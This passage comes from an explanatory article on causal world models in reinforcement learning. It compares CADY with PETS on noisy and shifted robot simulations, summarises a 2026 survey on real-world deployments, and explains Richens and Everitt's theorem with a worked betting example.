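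| 0.1 | 97 | 88 | 17 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 93 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 40 | 3 | 15 |
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CADY usually did better than PETS, but the results do not show that it resists noise better. Its lead was largest with no noise. On the first mission, PETS improved as the noise increased, up to a variance of 0.2, which suggests that something other than noise was limiting its performance. On the harder mission, CADY lost most of its success as the noise increased, and PETS did slightly better at variances of 0.2 and 0.5.

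The causal structure may not explain CADY's lead either. PETS had more than 250 times as many parameters, so it may have overfitted the fixed dataset that both models learned from. The robot's state has only three variables, two for position and one for direction, so a mask has little to remove. The errors also affected relevant variables, and a mask does not protect against errors in those.

Another simulated test changed the mechanisms by multiplying the robot's speed or turning commands by an unknown factor. CADY's error rose by 0.016 with the speed change and by 0.010 with the turning change. Murillo-González and colleagues attribute the difference to speed affecting both position coordinates, while turning affects only the direction. CADY had lower errors than the other models, including a smaller version of PETS and a model based on CDL's test. This supports the idea that a sparse model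 can limit how far a change spreads, although CADY's predictions still became worse until it retrained.

They then used CADY on a real Jackal without retraining it. This shows that the method can run on a physical robot, but they report no success rates or comparisons with other models for these runs. All the figures above come from simulation.

Evidence from deployed systems is even more limited. The January 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* reports no known real-world deployment of an online learning algorithm that explicitly uses a causal graph to learn more efficiently. This finding concerns efficiency, not robustness. The survey also focuses on systems that interact with people, such as health apps and tutoring software, so it may have missed deployments in robotics.

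The survey still describes causal graphs as promising where data are scarce. A graph reduces the number of relationships an agent has to learn, but a wrong graph introduces bias. One graph under consideration is for HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity. Researchers preparing for the app's fifth deployment drew an early version, which shows how suggestions to walk might affect users' activity and their engagement with the app. The survey recommends that before designers use such graphs in practice, they justify their assumptions, test how much errors in the graph matter, and show measurable gains.

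### Must a robust agent learn a causal model?

Supporters of causal models can also cite a proof by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, that an agent that makes optimal decisions under a sufficiently large set of shifts must have learned the causal model of the variables that affect its reward. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, they determine an approximate model, which becomes exact as the agent's losses approach zero.

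The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets on whether a door is open or closed and earns one point for a correct bet. An experimenter wants to know q, the probability that the door is open when someone forces the lever up. The experimenter offers the agent a series of known shifts, each of which forces the door shut with probability m and otherwise forces the lever up. The door is then open with probability (1 − m)q, so an optimal agent bets on "open" only while this probability is above one half. If the agent switches at m = 0.375, then 0.625q = 0.5 and q = 0.8.

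Repeating this with the lever forced down gives another probability. If the two differ, the lever affects the door. The general proof uses many such combinations of interventions to recover the graph and the probabilities. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that the true causal model is enough to find the best decision under any of these shifts.

The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the causal information, but not that the agent needs an explicit graph. A dense network could store this information in its ordinary weights, and an agent trained in many varied environments might acquire it without anyone adding a mask, a penalty on links or an independence test. The theorem also doesn't show which training method would need the least data to acquire it.

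The theorem's conditions are also demanding. The agent has to do well under a very large family of interventions and adapt its decision to each shift. An agent can keep opening doors when the clock shows a new time without having a complete causal model. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environment variables that affect its reward. In most reinforcement-learning tasks the decision does change them, as when an agent pushes a door open rather than betting on it.
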